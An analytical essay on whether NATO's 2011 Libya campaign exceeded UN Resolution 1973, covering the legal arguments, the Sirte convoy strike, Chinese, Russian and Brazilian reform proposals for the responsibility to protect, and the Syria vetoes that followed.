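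Strikes on command sites do not by themselves prove that NATO wanted to overthrow Qadhafi. Troops who shell a city need commanders and radios, so destroying a headquarters may protect people far from it. The arms deliveries and air cover for rebel advances are stronger evidence of that aim, because they helped one side capture territory.

Britain's House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee reached a similar conclusion about the campaign's purpose in September 2016. It reported that a limited intervention to protect civilians had turned into an "opportunist policy of regime change" (quoted in The Sunday Post) in the summer of 2011. It also found that the coalition had secured Benghazi within 24 hours, and that the British government could then have paused to try political engagement.

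Lord Richards, who was head of Britain's armed forces in 2011, had wanted something like this. He told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that he had tried to build "checkpoints" into the campaign to allow a return to politics. He said it was not exactly accurate that he had wanted to end the campaign after Benghazi. The committee examined British policy and did not rule on whether the war was legal, and Cameron declined to give evidence. Its conclusion that the purpose had changed still matters to the legal argument, because Cameron's own party held a majority on the committee.

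### The legal case for NATO

The case for NATO begins with paragraph 4, which authorised force in broad terms. Dapo Akande, an international lawyer writing on a University of Oxford blog in the first days of the campaign, argued that it covered far more than preventing massacres. He reasoned that the Council had protected towns as well as the civilians in them, so states could use force to stop an attack on a town even if it was aimed only at rebel fighters, whom an army may lawfully attack in a civil war. Akande concluded that the resolution's real aim was to stop Qadhafi's forces from winning the civil war.

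Akande also read the word "necessary" permissively, so that states did not have to prove each bomb was essential. When the Council authorised force over Kuwait in 1990, the goal of removing Iraqi forces and restoring peace in the area set the limit. In Libya, similarly, the test was whether the overall use of force was proportionate to the goal of protecting civilians and populated areas. Akande thought outsiders should leave commanders some discretion unless someone could show that a less forceful option was available. He thought states could even target Qadhafi personally if they deemed it necessary to protect civilians and populated areas.

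British officials disagreed about whether the resolution allowed attacks on Qadhafi personally. Cameron and General Richards (later Lord Richards) indicated that it did not, while the defence and foreign secretaries did not rule them out. The government was more confident about the campaign as a whole. Orford (2011) quotes its legal advice that Resolution 1973 gave "a clear and unequivocal legal basis" for using British forces to achieve the resolution's objectives, but that advice did not settle how far the objectives went.

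NATO's defenders can extend Akande's reasoning to the later months. Qadhafi's forces kept attacking populated areas for as long as they could. The UN commission found that they besieged Misrata from March to May, shelled it sporadically until August, and laid mines and fired cluster munitions there. When Tripoli fell, guards threw grenades into a warehouse full of prisoners and then fired through the door. Of the 157 prisoners, the commission could confirm only 51 survivors. If the government was the source of such attacks, removing it might have been the only lasting way to stop them.

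Paust argues in *Constitutionality of U.S. Participation in the United Nations-authorized War in Libya* that support for regime change eventually became "reasonably needed" to protect civilians. Mehrdad Payandeh, a German international lawyer, took a related position in the Virginia Journal of International Law in 2012. He argued that the Council had not authorised regime change as a goal in itself, but said force that helped to bring down the government could still fall within the mandate if protecting civilians required it.

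The arms deliveries need a further justification because Resolution 1970 had imposed an arms embargo. Paragraph 4 of Resolution 1973 applied "notwithstanding paragraph 9", the embargo provision, and Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, said that this wording let states arm the rebels. The text partly supports her, but the exception covers only measures to protect civilians and populated areas. It easily covers supplying rifles to people defending a besieged town, but covers supplying them for an advance on Tripoli only if taking the capital counts as protection.

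By July, the United States and other governments had recognised the rebels' council as Libya's governing authority. This gave them another possible argument, that the council could consent to force on Libya's behalf, which would remove the need for a broad reading of paragraph 4. But Qadhafi still held the capital, and if outside governments could supply consent by recognising the side they were already fighting for, the consent requirement would protect very few governments.

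### The legal case against NATO

Critics accept that the first strikes were lawful. In *The Legality of the NATO Bombing in Libya*, Ulfstein and Christiansen (2013) argue that the mandate clearly covered action to protect civilians, but that operations aimed at overthrowing Qadhafi were an illegal use of force. On their view, legality depended on each operation's purpose, so a campaign that was lawful in March could have become unlawful by August.

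The rest of the resolution gives this view some support. Helping the rebels advance after they had refused a truce is hard to reconcile with the Council's demand for an immediate ceasefire in paragraph 1 or its support for mediation in paragraph 2. The African Union plan is also relevant to Akande's test because it is the most obvious candidate for a less forceful option. A pause in the bombing would have shown whether Qadhafi meant to keep a truce, and NATO could have resumed if he broke it, as he might well have done.

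NATO's defenders can reply that the Council had not made the use of force depend on talks, and that Qadhafi had not stopped attacking. This answers the claim that NATO had to halt for the African Union, but it does not explain how air support for an offensive against a loyalist town protected its residents.

Corten and Koutroulis (2013) conclude that supporting the rebels exceeded the "necessary measures" that states could take to protect civilians. The laws of war also oblige states to ensure that others respect those laws. Corten and Koutroulis argue that states breached this duty by continuing to support the rebels, who were reportedly committing violations.

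The UN commission documented serious crimes by the rebels. Fighters from Misrata killed and tortured people from Tawergha, a town they associated with the government, and destroyed the town to make it uninhabitable. In October 2011 rebels executed between 65 and 78 captured soldiers and alleged loyalists at a hotel in Sirte. Rebel rocket and machine-gun fire damaged almost every building in the city, and the commission called the damage clearly indiscriminate. Paragraph 4 protected civilians whichever side they supported. NATO had warned the rebels early in the war that it might bomb them if they attacked civilians, but it is not known to have carried out the threat, even at Sirte.

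Early in the campaign, the Stimson Center argued that helping the rebels advance fell outside the mandate unless one treated the Qadhafi government itself as an imminent threat to civilians anywhere in Libya. It said that this reasoning "leads directly to regime change". Sustainable Security quotes Gareth Evans, the former Australian foreign minister who co-chaired the 2001 commission on R2P, as saying that NATO had stretched the mandate to "the absolute limit".

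A state interpreting a Council resolution can also look beyond its text. In a 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice said that the interpreter might need to consider what Council members said when they adopted the resolution and how the Council and affected states behaved afterwards. The speeches on the night of the vote on Resolution 1973 do not settle the matter, because the ambassadors described its purpose differently. The Council's later conduct supports NATO's case a little more. In September 2011, after Tripoli had fallen, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2009, with China and Russia voting in favour. The Council said it would keep the authorisation under review but did not end it, though this did not mean that it approved everything NATO had done under it.

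On balance, the evidence favours the critics' view that NATO exceeded its mandate in the later part of the campaign. Paragraph 4 was broad enough to cover attacks on besieging troops, their supplies and their commanders anywhere in the country. But it would set no effective limit if any government still fighting counted as a continuing threat to every civilian. The Council could have authorised states to defeat Qadhafi, but it did not. The case is not conclusive, because the Council chose open-ended language and several members voted for it knowing that the sponsors wanted Qadhafi gone.

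### Testing the strike on Qadhafi's convoy

Whether Resolution 1973 allowed NATO's attack on a convoy near Sirte on 20 October depends largely on what counts as a threat to civilians. According to a statement NATO issued the next day, about 75 vehicles were leaving the city at high speed and trying to force their way around its outskirts. An aircraft destroyed one of them and the convoy scattered. Around 20 vehicles then continued south, and a second attack destroyed or damaged about 11 vehicles. NATO said the convoy was carrying large amounts of weapons and ammunition and endangered local civilians. It also said it had not known Qadhafi was there.

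The parts of paragraph 4 apply as follows:

- Authorised states: The attackers were UN members acting through a regional organisation that had taken on the operation openly. This condition presents no difficulty.
- No occupation force: NATO used aircraft. The foreign advisers elsewhere in Libya did not control territory as an occupying army does, so they do not change the result.
- All necessary measures: Bombing an armed column is a normal military measure. On Akande's reading, NATO did not have to prove that it had no other way to stop the convoy, but the attack still had to serve the goal that the Council had set.
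- Civilians and civilian populated areas: NATO said that it was protecting the local population. It did not name a town that the convoy was approaching, and the vehicles were leaving the nearest city.
- Under threat of attack: The men in the convoy were armed and might have attacked people later or kept the war going. But they were escaping from a siege, and NATO's statement did not describe any attack that they were preparing.

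The strike therefore fits the mandate only if armed loyalists counted as a threat to civilians wherever they were going. That might have been plausible in April, when Qadhafi had an army that could retake towns. It was much less plausible in October, when he had lost the capital and the rebels surrounding Sirte were firing rockets into the city. A pilot watching armed vehicles break out of a siege could not know where they would go next, which is a reason not to blame the crew. The decision to keep aircraft over Sirte to support the siege is harder to defend.

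The laws of war are more favourable to NATO, because they allow attacks on retreating fighters who have not surrendered, as long as the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Akande warned against confusing those rules with the limits the Council sets. The convoy may have been a lawful target under the laws of war, and the attack may still have fallen outside the purpose for which the Council had authorised force.

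### Was a massacre in Benghazi likely?

The Foreign Affairs Committee also questioned the original reason for the intervention. It concluded that the available evidence did not support the claim that Qadhafi would have ordered a massacre in Benghazi. British strategy, it said, rested on "erroneous assumptions" and an "incomplete understanding" of the evidence. It said the government could not verify the threat to civilians, took parts of Qadhafi's rhetoric at face value and failed to recognise that the rebels included a significant Islamist element. It also found no evidence that officials had properly analysed the rebellion.

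In February, Qadhafi promised to cleanse Libya "house by house". On 17 March, he said that his forces would show no mercy to those who resisted in Benghazi, but in the same speech he offered to spare rebels who gave up their weapons.

In International Security in 2013, the American political scientist Alan Kuperman made the fullest argument that the danger had been exaggerated. Kuperman pointed out that government forces had retaken several towns in March without massacring the inhabitants. In Misrata, where the fighting was especially heavy, only 30 of the 949 people wounded in the first seven weeks were women or children. Kuperman took this as evidence that the army was aiming at fighters, almost all of whom were men. About 1,000 people had died across Libya when the bombing began, and government forces were close to victory. Kuperman estimated that the intervention made the war about six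 times as long and increased deaths at least sevenfold.

The low share of women and children among the victims in Misrata does not show that they were fighters, because most of the protesters whom soldiers shot in February were probably men too. The UN commission found that the protesters' wounds were mainly to the head and chest, and concluded that this indicated an intention to kill. Doctors in Tripoli told the commission that morgues had received more than 200 bodies on 20 and 21 February. A senior military figure said that the 32nd Brigade had given orders to shoot civilians. Kuperman's estimate of the deaths also assumes that capturing Benghazi would have ended the war rather than started a long insurgency or a wave of reprisals.

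Hellyer (2016), in *The imperfect nature of the UK's Libya report*, accepts much of the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's criticism of how Britain handled the intervention but says the committee underestimated Qadhafi and the threat he posed to civilians. Alison Pargeter, a Libya specialist, was more cautious in her evidence to the committee, saying that the period had been very chaotic, that it was hard to establish what was happening on the ground, and that Qadhafi had always been rather unpredictable.

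There was a serious possibility that government forces would kill many people in Benghazi, given what they had already done to protesters and later did to prisoners. The evidence does not show that a massacre on the scale of Srebrenica was imminent, although some supporters of the intervention implied that it was. The Security Council did not need such certainty to act, since an army advancing on a city of several hundred thousand people was plainly a threat. Kuperman's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the wisdom of the intervention than to the legality of its first days.

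### Libya after the intervention

The rebels' victory did not produce a stable government. Militias kept their weapons and competed for control of ministries, ports and oil, while arms from Qadhafi's stores spread across the region. In 2014 the country split between rival governments in the east and west. Islamic State took over Sirte in 2015 and held it for more than a year. In 2019 Khalifa Haftar, the commander who dominates eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli with help from Russian mercenaries, and Turkey intervened to stop him. A ceasefire in October 2020 ended the main fighting, but the national elections planned for December 2021 did not take place. Libya still had rival administrations in August 2025, when the UN envoy, Hanna Tetteh, presented a plan to unite them and hold elections within 12 to 18 months.

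The Foreign Affairs Committee blamed much of the early collapse on the lack of a plan for Libya after Qadhafi. Critics go further and treat the collapse as proof that the intervention was wrong from the start. In *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya*, Jeangène Vilmer (2016) disputes many of the criticisms but notes that the charge of a "cure worse than the disease" is common in Western public opinion and ubiquitous among the BRICS countries, which include China and Russia. Nobody can know how Libya would have fared if Qadhafi had retaken Benghazi. Libyan leaders and the foreign governments that armed them also made many of the decisions that led to the later wars.

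The disorder does not show that NATO broke the terms of Resolution 1973, since a lawful war can end badly. But the disorder and the dispute over the mandate are connected. The mandate to protect civilians included no instructions for replacing a government, so the coalition had little guidance once it had helped to remove Qadhafi. The resolution also banned occupation, which ruled out the kind of foreign force that might have disarmed the militias without Libyan consent.

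## What did China and Russia object to, and what rules did they want instead?

Chinese and Russian officials seldom set out their whole case against the Libya campaign in one place, but their statements between March 2011 and September 2013 contain six complaints: that force was used before diplomacy had been exhausted, that the mandate was vague, that NATO took sides in a civil war, that it removed a government, that nobody had to account for the bombing, and that Libya fell into chaos afterwards. These complaints call for different remedies. Tighter drafting would fix a vague mandate, and a reporting rule might make states account for their bombing, but neither would satisfy a government that objects to foreigners removing a ruler under any mandate.

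### Force before diplomacy, under a loose mandate

The Chinese and Russian foreign ministries both expressed regret as soon as the strikes began. According to the Atlantic Council's *China and Russia express regret over coalition attacks in Libya*, the Chinese spokeswoman, Jiang Yu, said that China consistently disagreed with the use of force in international relations, and the Russian ministry complained that the Security Council's resolution on Libya had been "hastily approved".

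Neither government said that the UN should stay out of Libya. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Jiang Yu's Remarks on the Adoption of UNSC Resolution* (2011), Jiang backed mediation by the UN envoy, the African Union and the Arab League. China Daily (2011) reported that in June China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, told an envoy of Qadhafi's government that a ceasefire was "a top priority". Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had called for an immediate ceasefire in April. But a ceasefire that spring would probably have kept Qadhafi in Tripoli, at least for a while, so calls for one were partly about the outcome of the war.

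Russia complained more forcefully than China about the resolution's vagueness. On the night of the vote, Churkin pointed out that the text lacked limits on force, and Putin attacked the text four days later. Over time, Moscow shifted the blame from the wording to the states that had applied it. In the foreign policy concept that Putin approved in February 2013, the Russian Federation (2013) condemned "arbitrary interpretation" of Council resolutions and attempts to pass off violations of international law as its "creative" application. Blaming those states suited Moscow because, if the text was at fault, Russia had to explain why it had let the text through.

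### Taking sides and removing a government

The charge became more specific on 15 April 2011, when Lavrov said after talks with NATO's foreign ministers in Berlin that actions in Libya went beyond the mandate "in a number of cases", according to Dunya News' *NATO exceeds UN mandate in Libya*. Russia later went further and treated the whole campaign as an abuse.

Chinese officials were more guarded. A week after Lavrov spoke, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Hong Lei whether Britain was breaking the resolution by sending 20 military advisers to Benghazi. Hong did not answer directly, but said that China "disapproves of any action that goes beyond the authorization" of the Council (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hong Lei's Remarks on the Issue of Libya*, 2011). Hong said much the same on 30 June about French weapons drops, and Arab News (2011)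 took this as part of a Chinese complaint that Western countries were actively taking sides. Both times, Hong implied a breach without saying which paragraph of the resolution had been broken.

South Africa also objected to regime change, although it had voted for Resolution 1973 rather than abstaining. Within days of the first strikes, President Zuma said "no to the regime change doctrine", SAnews reported in *World steps up criticism of Western air strikes in Libya*.

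Russia's record on this point is less consistent than its later statements suggest. At the G8 summit in Deauville in May 2011, Medvedev joined the American, British and French leaders in declaring that Qadhafi had lost all legitimacy and had to go. Russia then offered to mediate his departure. It recognised the rebels' council as Libya's government on 1 September, and China followed on 12 September, while loyalists still held Sirte. In 2011, then, Russia objected much more to how Qadhafi was removed than to his removal. This was not hypocrisy, because a government can want a ruler to leave and still object to others bombing him out of office.

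Putin hardened Russia's position in an article on foreign policy that he published in the newspaper Moskovskiye Novosti on 27 February 2012, a week before the election that returned him to the presidency. He argued that several states had used humanitarian slogans as cover for giving air support to one side in a civil war, and that nobody should allow a "Libyan scenario" in Syria. RIA Novosti's *No "Libyan scenario" for Syria* (2012) summarised his argument that Western-backed intervention would not bring democracy there and would undermine the authority of the UN.

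In the same article, Putin (2012) accused the United States of "political engineering" in regions that mattered to Russia and "during Russian elections". He had blamed Washington for encouraging the large protests that followed the parliamentary election of December 2011. He therefore saw foreign help for another country's opposition as a domestic problem too.

### Dead civilians and a broken country

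Within days of the first strikes, both governments accused the coalition of harming the civilians it had come to protect. China Daily (2011) quoted Jiang as saying that China opposed "abuse of force causing more civilian casualties", and cited reports that at least 64 Libyans had died in the first weekend. The Russian ministry's spokesman called on the coalition to stop the "non-selective use of force".

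On 4 May, according to UN records, Russia's representative told the Council that NATO air strikes had caused some of the growing civilian casualties, and backed an International Criminal Court inquiry into all parties. In December Churkin asked for an investigation of the deaths. Susan Rice dismissed the request as an attempt to distract attention from Syria. It may well have been, but later UN and Human Rights Watch investigations supported the complaint about accountability, though not the charge of indiscriminate bombing.

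The complaint about chaos came last because it depended on what happened after the war. At a General Assembly discussion of R2P in September 2013, the Russian delegate cited Libya as a case where ill-considered protection had led to chaos (Russian Mission to the UN, *Informal Interactive Dialogue on the Responsibility to Protect at the General Assembly*, 2013). This is the weakest of the six complaints as a legal argument, but it has held up best as a practical warning.

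### Where Beijing and Moscow differ

Russia made the accusation at the highest level, named NATO, demanded investigations and wrote its objections into state doctrine. China mostly left the accusation to spokespeople who referred to "relevant parties". The harshest Chinese criticism came from a scholar at a government think tank.

China and Russia also object to somewhat different things. Rae and Orchard (2016), in *Russia and the Responsibility to Protect*, describe a "bifurcated understanding" in which Russia is hostile to the parts of R2P that intrude on sovereignty but is willing to violate other states' sovereignty on behalf of its own citizens and historic allies. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2016) calls China's stance "committed but cautious". China agrees that the world should act to prevent and halt atrocities, but wants the state concerned to remain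 in charge and resists approaches it considers confrontational.

If these descriptions are right, China objects mainly to coercion without consent, whoever does the coercing. Russia is more concerned with who decides, and objects most strongly when Western governments do. A future proposal that satisfied one of them might therefore not satisfy the other.

### Brazil's "responsibility while protecting"

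Brazil, which had also abstained on Resolution 1973, made the first detailed attempt to repair R2P after Libya. *Brazil´s Responsibility while Protecting* quotes President Dilma Rousseff telling the General Assembly in September 2011 that much was said about the responsibility to protect and little about "responsibility while protecting". According to *Brazil as a Norm Entrepeneur* (2013), a group of young diplomats then quickly drafted a concept paper. Brazil's ambassador, Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, presented it to the Security Council on 9 November, less than three weeks after Qadhafi's death.

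Brazil accepted R2P and added conditions for using force in its name. The main ones in the paper were these:

- Prevention and peaceful means: States should favour preventive diplomacy, and must exhaust all peaceful means of protecting civilians before they turn to force.
- Authorisation: The Security Council must approve any use of force. In exceptional circumstances the General Assembly could do so instead.
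- Limits: Each authorisation must have legal, operational and time limits, and those who act on it must respect its letter and spirit.
- Harm: Force must cause as little violence and instability as possible, and must never do more harm than the Council authorised it to prevent.
- Proportion: Military action must be proportionate and confined to the objectives that the Council has set.
- Monitoring: The Council needs better procedures for assessing how states interpret and apply its resolutions, and must hold them to account.

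Monitoring was the most original of these because, under Resolution 1973, even if most Council members had thought the bombing had gone too far, they could not have stopped it without risking a veto.

Brazil never specified the procedure. Tourinho, Stuenkel and Brockmeier (2015) conclude that it raised important questions and helped change the debate, but did not develop its idea into specific proposals. The simplest option would have been an expiry date, after which the intervening states would need another Council vote to continue. But a single permanent member could then veto the renewal and end an operation with troops committed and civilians still at risk, so the three Western permanent members had little reason to accept an expiry date.

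The rule on harm is attractive but hard to apply because, as the argument over Benghazi shows, nobody can count the deaths an intervention prevented. A commander therefore could not know during the war whether the operation still satisfied the rule.

Western governments objected mainly to the order in which Brazil wanted R2P applied. Since 2009 the UN has described R2P as three pillars. Tocci (2014), in *Europe, the United States and Global Human Rights Governance*, lists them as a state's duty to protect its own people, other states' duty to help it, and collective action when it fails. Brazil's paper said that these should follow in strict chronological order. Critics replied that a government can kill thousands of people while diplomats work through the earlier steps. Brazil softened its position during 2012, describing the sequence as a matter of logic and prudence.

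Several circumstances help explain why Brazil stopped pressing the proposal. Its term on the Security Council ended in December 2011, seven weeks after Viotti presented the paper, so it lost the best place to negotiate new Council procedures. The foreign minister, Antonio Patriota, took part in a debate the Brazilian government organised on the idea at UN headquarters in February 2012, but he left office in August 2013. Rousseff took less interest in diplomacy than her predecessor. The initiative also had little support from powerful states. Western governments suspected that its purpose was obstruction, and China and Russia did not need a new procedure because they had vetoes. In a statement on R2P, the Brazilian government (2014) emphasised development, food security and other non-coercive kinds of protection, and said that the first consideration should be "not making matters worse".

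### China's "responsible protection"

The Chinese counterpart began as a newspaper article. Ruan Zongze, vice-president of the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank, published it on 15 March 2012 as China Daily's *UN-authorized humanitarian intervention should seek to protect innocent civilians* (2012). Ruan was much more hostile to R2P than Brazil had been. The article called it the latest in a line of Western theories for interfering in other countries, and said that in Libya it had proved to be "the pursuit of hegemony in the name of humanity". Ruan also cited over 5,000 armed groups outside the control of Libya's new government. The article then proposed six elements:

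- Whom to protect: Intervention should protect innocent civilians and regional peace and stability, and not particular political factions or armed forces.
- Who may authorise it: Only the Security Council has the legitimacy to do so. No other body and no individual state may claim the right.
- When force is allowed: All diplomatic and political means must be exhausted first, even though they usually take a long time.
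- What it is for: The goal is to prevent or relieve a humanitarian disaster, and not to overthrow a government.
- What comes afterwards: The country must receive sustained support for reconstruction.
- Who checks: The UN should set up a monitoring mechanism and an effective system of evaluation and accountability.

Ruan published a longer version in June 2012, and in October 2013 the institute held a conference on the concept in Beijing. Gareth Evans, whose commission had invented R2P, spoke there. In *The Responsibility to Protect*, Evans (2013) began by restating the problem R2P was meant to solve, the world's continuing failure to prevent or halt mass atrocities.

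The concept never became declared Chinese policy. Sustainable Security's *China and the Responsibility to Protect* (2016) notes that Beijing had not explicitly adopted it, but treats it as having implicit support. Stuenkel (2015), in *Responsible Protection*, calls it "semiofficial" and takes it as a sign that Chinese discussion of mass atrocities is more sophisticated than outsiders often assume. Beijing had good reason not to adopt it formally, because the Foreign Ministry's 2005 position paper had rejected any general criteria for the use of force, and Ruan's six elements are general criteria. While they remained a scholar's idea, China could use them to criticise NATO without committing itself to approve an operation that met all six.

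The 2001 commission had proposed its own criteria: just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects and right authority. The 2005 summit left them out. The three sets compare as follows.

| Question | 2001 commission | Responsibility while protecting | Responsible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise force? | The Security Council first; other bodies might act if it fails | The Council, or exceptionally the General Assembly | The Council only |
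| Must peaceful means come first? | Yes, unless there are reasonable grounds to think they would fail | Yes, all of them | Yes, all diplomatic and political means |
| May force bring down a government? | Not as a goal, but it may disable a government's capacity to harm its people | Only the Council's stated objectives count | Overthrow may not be the goal |
| What limits the harm? | Minimum necessary force and a reasonable chance of success | No more harm than the action was meant to prevent | No separate test |
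| Who checks? | No dedicated procedure | New Council procedures | A UN monitoring mechanism |
| What follows? | A responsibility to rebuild | No separate duty | Sustained support for reconstruction |

Much of Ruan's list is therefore old. The commission had also rejected regime change as an aim and wanted outsiders to help rebuild. The two differ on when force may be used and who may authorise it. The commission thought that states need not try every peaceful option before using force while people were dying. It also accepted that the Council might not be the final authority when a veto paralysed it, and on that point Brazil was closer to the commission than to China.

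Ruan's rule on overthrow concerns the goal of an operation, and defenders of the intervention said NATO's goal was protection and Qadhafi's fall was a consequence. Ruan clearly meant to exclude what happened in Libya, but the article includes no test for telling a goal from a foreseen result.

### Could a real operation meet the Chinese conditions?

The Australian-led force in East Timor in 1999 met all of Ruan's conditions except a separate system of evaluation. After the territory voted for independence from Indonesia, militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people and drove much of the population from its homes. The Council unanimously authorised a force under Chapter VII. The force overthrew no government and reported to the Council, and the UN ran the territory until independence in 2002. But Indonesia had agreed, under heavy pressure, to let the troops in,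 so the operation did not have to protect people against a government that refused.

Rwanda is a harder test of Ruan's conditions. In June 1994, more than two months into the genocide, the Council authorised a French-led force with a neutral, strictly humanitarian mission and a two-month limit. China abstained. On paper, the mandate met Ruan's conditions on authority, factions and purpose. But most of the victims were already dead, and many organisers of the genocide escaped through the zone that the French troops controlled. The killing stopped because a rebel army defeated the government. Outside forces fighting beside the rebels would probably have saved more people, but they would have broken Ruan's rules against helping a faction and overthrowing a government.

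States can sometimes protect people from a hostile government without removing it. From 1991, American, British and French aircraft kept Saddam Hussein's forces away from the Kurds of northern Iraq, and Saddam stayed in power. Protecting the Kurds this way took twelve years of patrols. It also failed Ruan's test of authority because, as Tocci points out, the Council had not mandated the no-fly zone.

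Requiring that all political means be exhausted before force is used would have changed the intervention in Libya. On 19 March 2011, government armour was at the edge of Benghazi and the African Union's mediators were not due to fly in until the next day, so political means had clearly not been exhausted. Applied literally, the condition would have kept the French aircraft on the ground that morning. If diplomacy counts as exhausted once an assault is about to begin, the condition would have allowed the first strikes but ruled out much of what NATO did later.

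Operations can meet these conditions fairly easily when the government consents. The conditions are hardest to meet when the government is itself doing the killing and will not stop, which is the situation R2P's provision for force was written for. The Council would also have to judge whether diplomacy had been exhausted, so in practice that condition would be met only when China and the other permanent members were prepared to accept that it had been.

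### From whether to protect to how

Brockmeier et al. (2015), in *The Impact of the Libya Intervention Debates on Norms of Protection*, argue that the dispute shifted the R2P debate from whether outsiders may ever use force to protect a population, the main question for two decades, to how states should use it. Resolution 1973 had shown that even China and Russia could let the Council authorise such force against a functioning government without its consent.

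Some European governments, campaigners and academics who supported R2P came to agree with states that had always distrusted it, because both thought NATO had gone too far. Brockmeier et al. also reject the idea that Libya either established R2P or ended it. They note that the Council later authorised force to protect civilians in several African conflicts, while the dispute over Libya deepened its deadlock on Syria.

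This describes the general debate better than it describes Russia's position. Brazil was certainly arguing about method, but a single abstention does not show that Russia or China had accepted the principle. Ruan's conditions can also look like a discussion of method, even though they would almost never allow intervention at all.

### Doctrine and votes since Libya

Neither government has publicly repudiated the 2005 agreement. At the September 2013 discussion, the Russian Mission to the UN endorsed the 2005 text and each state's primary duty to protect its people, and spoke sympathetically of Brazil's idea. It rejected "humanitarian intervention" as having no basis in international law. It also objected to the word "atrocities", which has no agreed legal definition, so states can stretch it. According to Adams (2013), in *International Security, Human Rights and the Responsibility to Protect*,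 the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy held a conference on R2P in Moscow the next month, the first that the Russian government had hosted.

Russian doctrine was blunter. In its 2013 concept, Russia called it unacceptable for states to intervene militarily "on the pretext of implementing the concept" of R2P when this undermined sovereign equality. It also condemned efforts to overthrow legitimate authorities "under the pretext of protecting civilian population", clearly referring to Libya. The word "pretext" left room for genuine protection with the Council's approval, but the document gave no example of it. Russia repeated the warning about R2P in the next edition, in 2016.

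In May 2021 China and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution that put R2P on the Assembly's annual agenda and asked the Secretary-General for a report every year. It passed by 115 votes to 15, with 28 abstentions, and many states that had criticised NATO voted in favour or abstained. The resolution created no right to use force and did not change the 2005 text, so a vote against it was not a vote against protecting people from genocide. But the Chinese and Russian votes showed how little either government wanted R2P to gain a permanent place in the UN's work.

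*The Concept of the Foreign Policy of the Russian Federation* (Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) no longer mentions R2P in its sections on international law and on peace and security, but it keeps the objections in broader terms. It commits Russia to opposing arbitrary readings of the UN Charter, attempts to "bypass the prerogatives of the UN Security Council" and interference aimed at "unconstitutional regime change". It also states that Article 51 is an adequate basis for self-defence and needs no revision.

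The same document gives Russia's own forces more latitude. Their tasks include preventing an attack on Russia or its allies and protecting Russian citizens abroad. They may also restore peace on behalf of the Security Council "or other collective security structures" to which Russia belongs, within those organisations' own areas. The concept does not say that such an organisation must first get the Council's approval, a condition Russia had insisted on for NATO.

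## Did Libya cause the Syria vetoes?

Russia vetoed eighteen Security Council drafts on Syria between 2011 and 2023, and China joined it on ten of them. None of the drafts would have authorised force. Russian officials said Libya had made them distrust Western assurances, and the experience probably hardened both governments' positions. But Russia kept vetoing drafts after the sponsors had met its original objection, and it had its own reasons to protect Syria's government. China had much less at stake in Syria and never vetoed a Syria draft alone.

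### October 2011: the "Libyan scenario"

Protests against President Bashar al-Assad spread across Syria in March 2011, the month the bombing of Libya began, and Syrian forces shot at the crowds. Britain's ambassador said almost 3,000 civilians had been killed by early October. In August the Council had condemned the violence in a presidential statement, which members adopt without a vote. Britain, France, Germany and Portugal then proposed a resolution.

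The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011) describes a mild draft. It would have condemned "grave and systematic human rights violations", demanded that the authorities stop using force against civilians, and called for a Syrian-led political process. After 30 days the Council would have considered its options, including measures under Article 41, which covers sanctions but not force. The sponsors had already dropped sanctions from the text. On 4 October nine members voted in favour, the minimum needed, but China and Russia voted against. Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa abstained.

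Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, repeatedly cited Libya. He said the Council could not consider Syria apart from the Libyan experience, in which a demand for a ceasefire had turned into a civil war and an arms embargo into a naval blockade. He was alarmed that some saw the Libyan operation as a model for NATO. Three days later, President Medvedev was more specific, saying the sponsors had refused a Russian clause against foreign military interference, which meant they were "not excluding a repetition of the Libyan scenario", according to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011).

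Susan Rice, the US ambassador, answered that the draft had nothing to do with Libya or military intervention, and called the suggestion a ruse by those who would rather sell arms to Syria. Churkin had also told the Council that the vote was about a conflict of political approaches rather than acceptable wording, an objection that no clause could have met. He warned that Assad's fall could destabilise the region.

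China's ambassador, Li Baodong, did not mention Libya, at least in the UN's summary. He said that sanctions might make the situation worse and that Council action had to respect the principle of non-interference.

### February 2012: a draft that ruled out force

Four months later the sponsors gave Russia much of what Medvedev had asked for. Morocco introduced a draft supporting a peace plan that the Arab League had adopted on 22 January. An early version, circulated on 30 January as *DRAFT UNSCR*, included a clause stating that nothing in the resolution "compels States to resort to the use of force". The clause was weak, because states that are not compelled to use force may still choose to. In the final version the sponsors expressly ruled out measures under Article 42, which covers the use of force.

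Britain's ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, listed further concessions in the record of the UN Security Council's *6711th meeting* (2012). The sponsors had cut a passage on weapons because some members thought it amounted to an arms embargo, and had dropped a mention of the Arab League's sanctions because it might imply UN sanctions. "We removed every possible excuse", he said. On 4 February thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia voted against.

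Neither Churkin nor Li named Libya when explaining their votes. Churkin accused influential governments of "calling for regime change" and encouraging armed struggle. He said the sponsors had ignored Russian amendments that would have required the opposition to distance itself from extremists and required armed groups to stop their attacks as the army left the cities. Li supported the amendments, objected to pressing Syria's government towards "a prejudged result of the dialogue", and complained that the sponsors had forced a vote while members were still divided.

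The complaint about regime change had some basis. The United Nations' *Security Council Members Diverge over Path towards Implementation of Draft Resolution* reports that at a ministerial debate a few days earlier, Western and Arab ministers pressed for a text supporting a plan under which Assad would step aside. Germany's ambassador denied that the final draft called for regime change, and the draft would not have obliged Assad to go. But the Council would still have endorsed the League's decision of 22 January, and China and Russia could reasonably expect other governments to use that endorsement against him.

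### July 2012 and May 2014: sanctions and prosecutions

In April 2012 the Council did agree, by 15 votes to 0, to send up to 30 unarmed military observers to Syria (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 2042 (2012)*, 2012). A week later it set up a mission of up to 300. Syria's government had promised to support the monitoring. The observers were to monitor a ceasefire and a six-point peace plan drawn up by Kofi Annan, the envoy of the UN and the Arab League. The violence grew worse, and in June they suspended their patrols.

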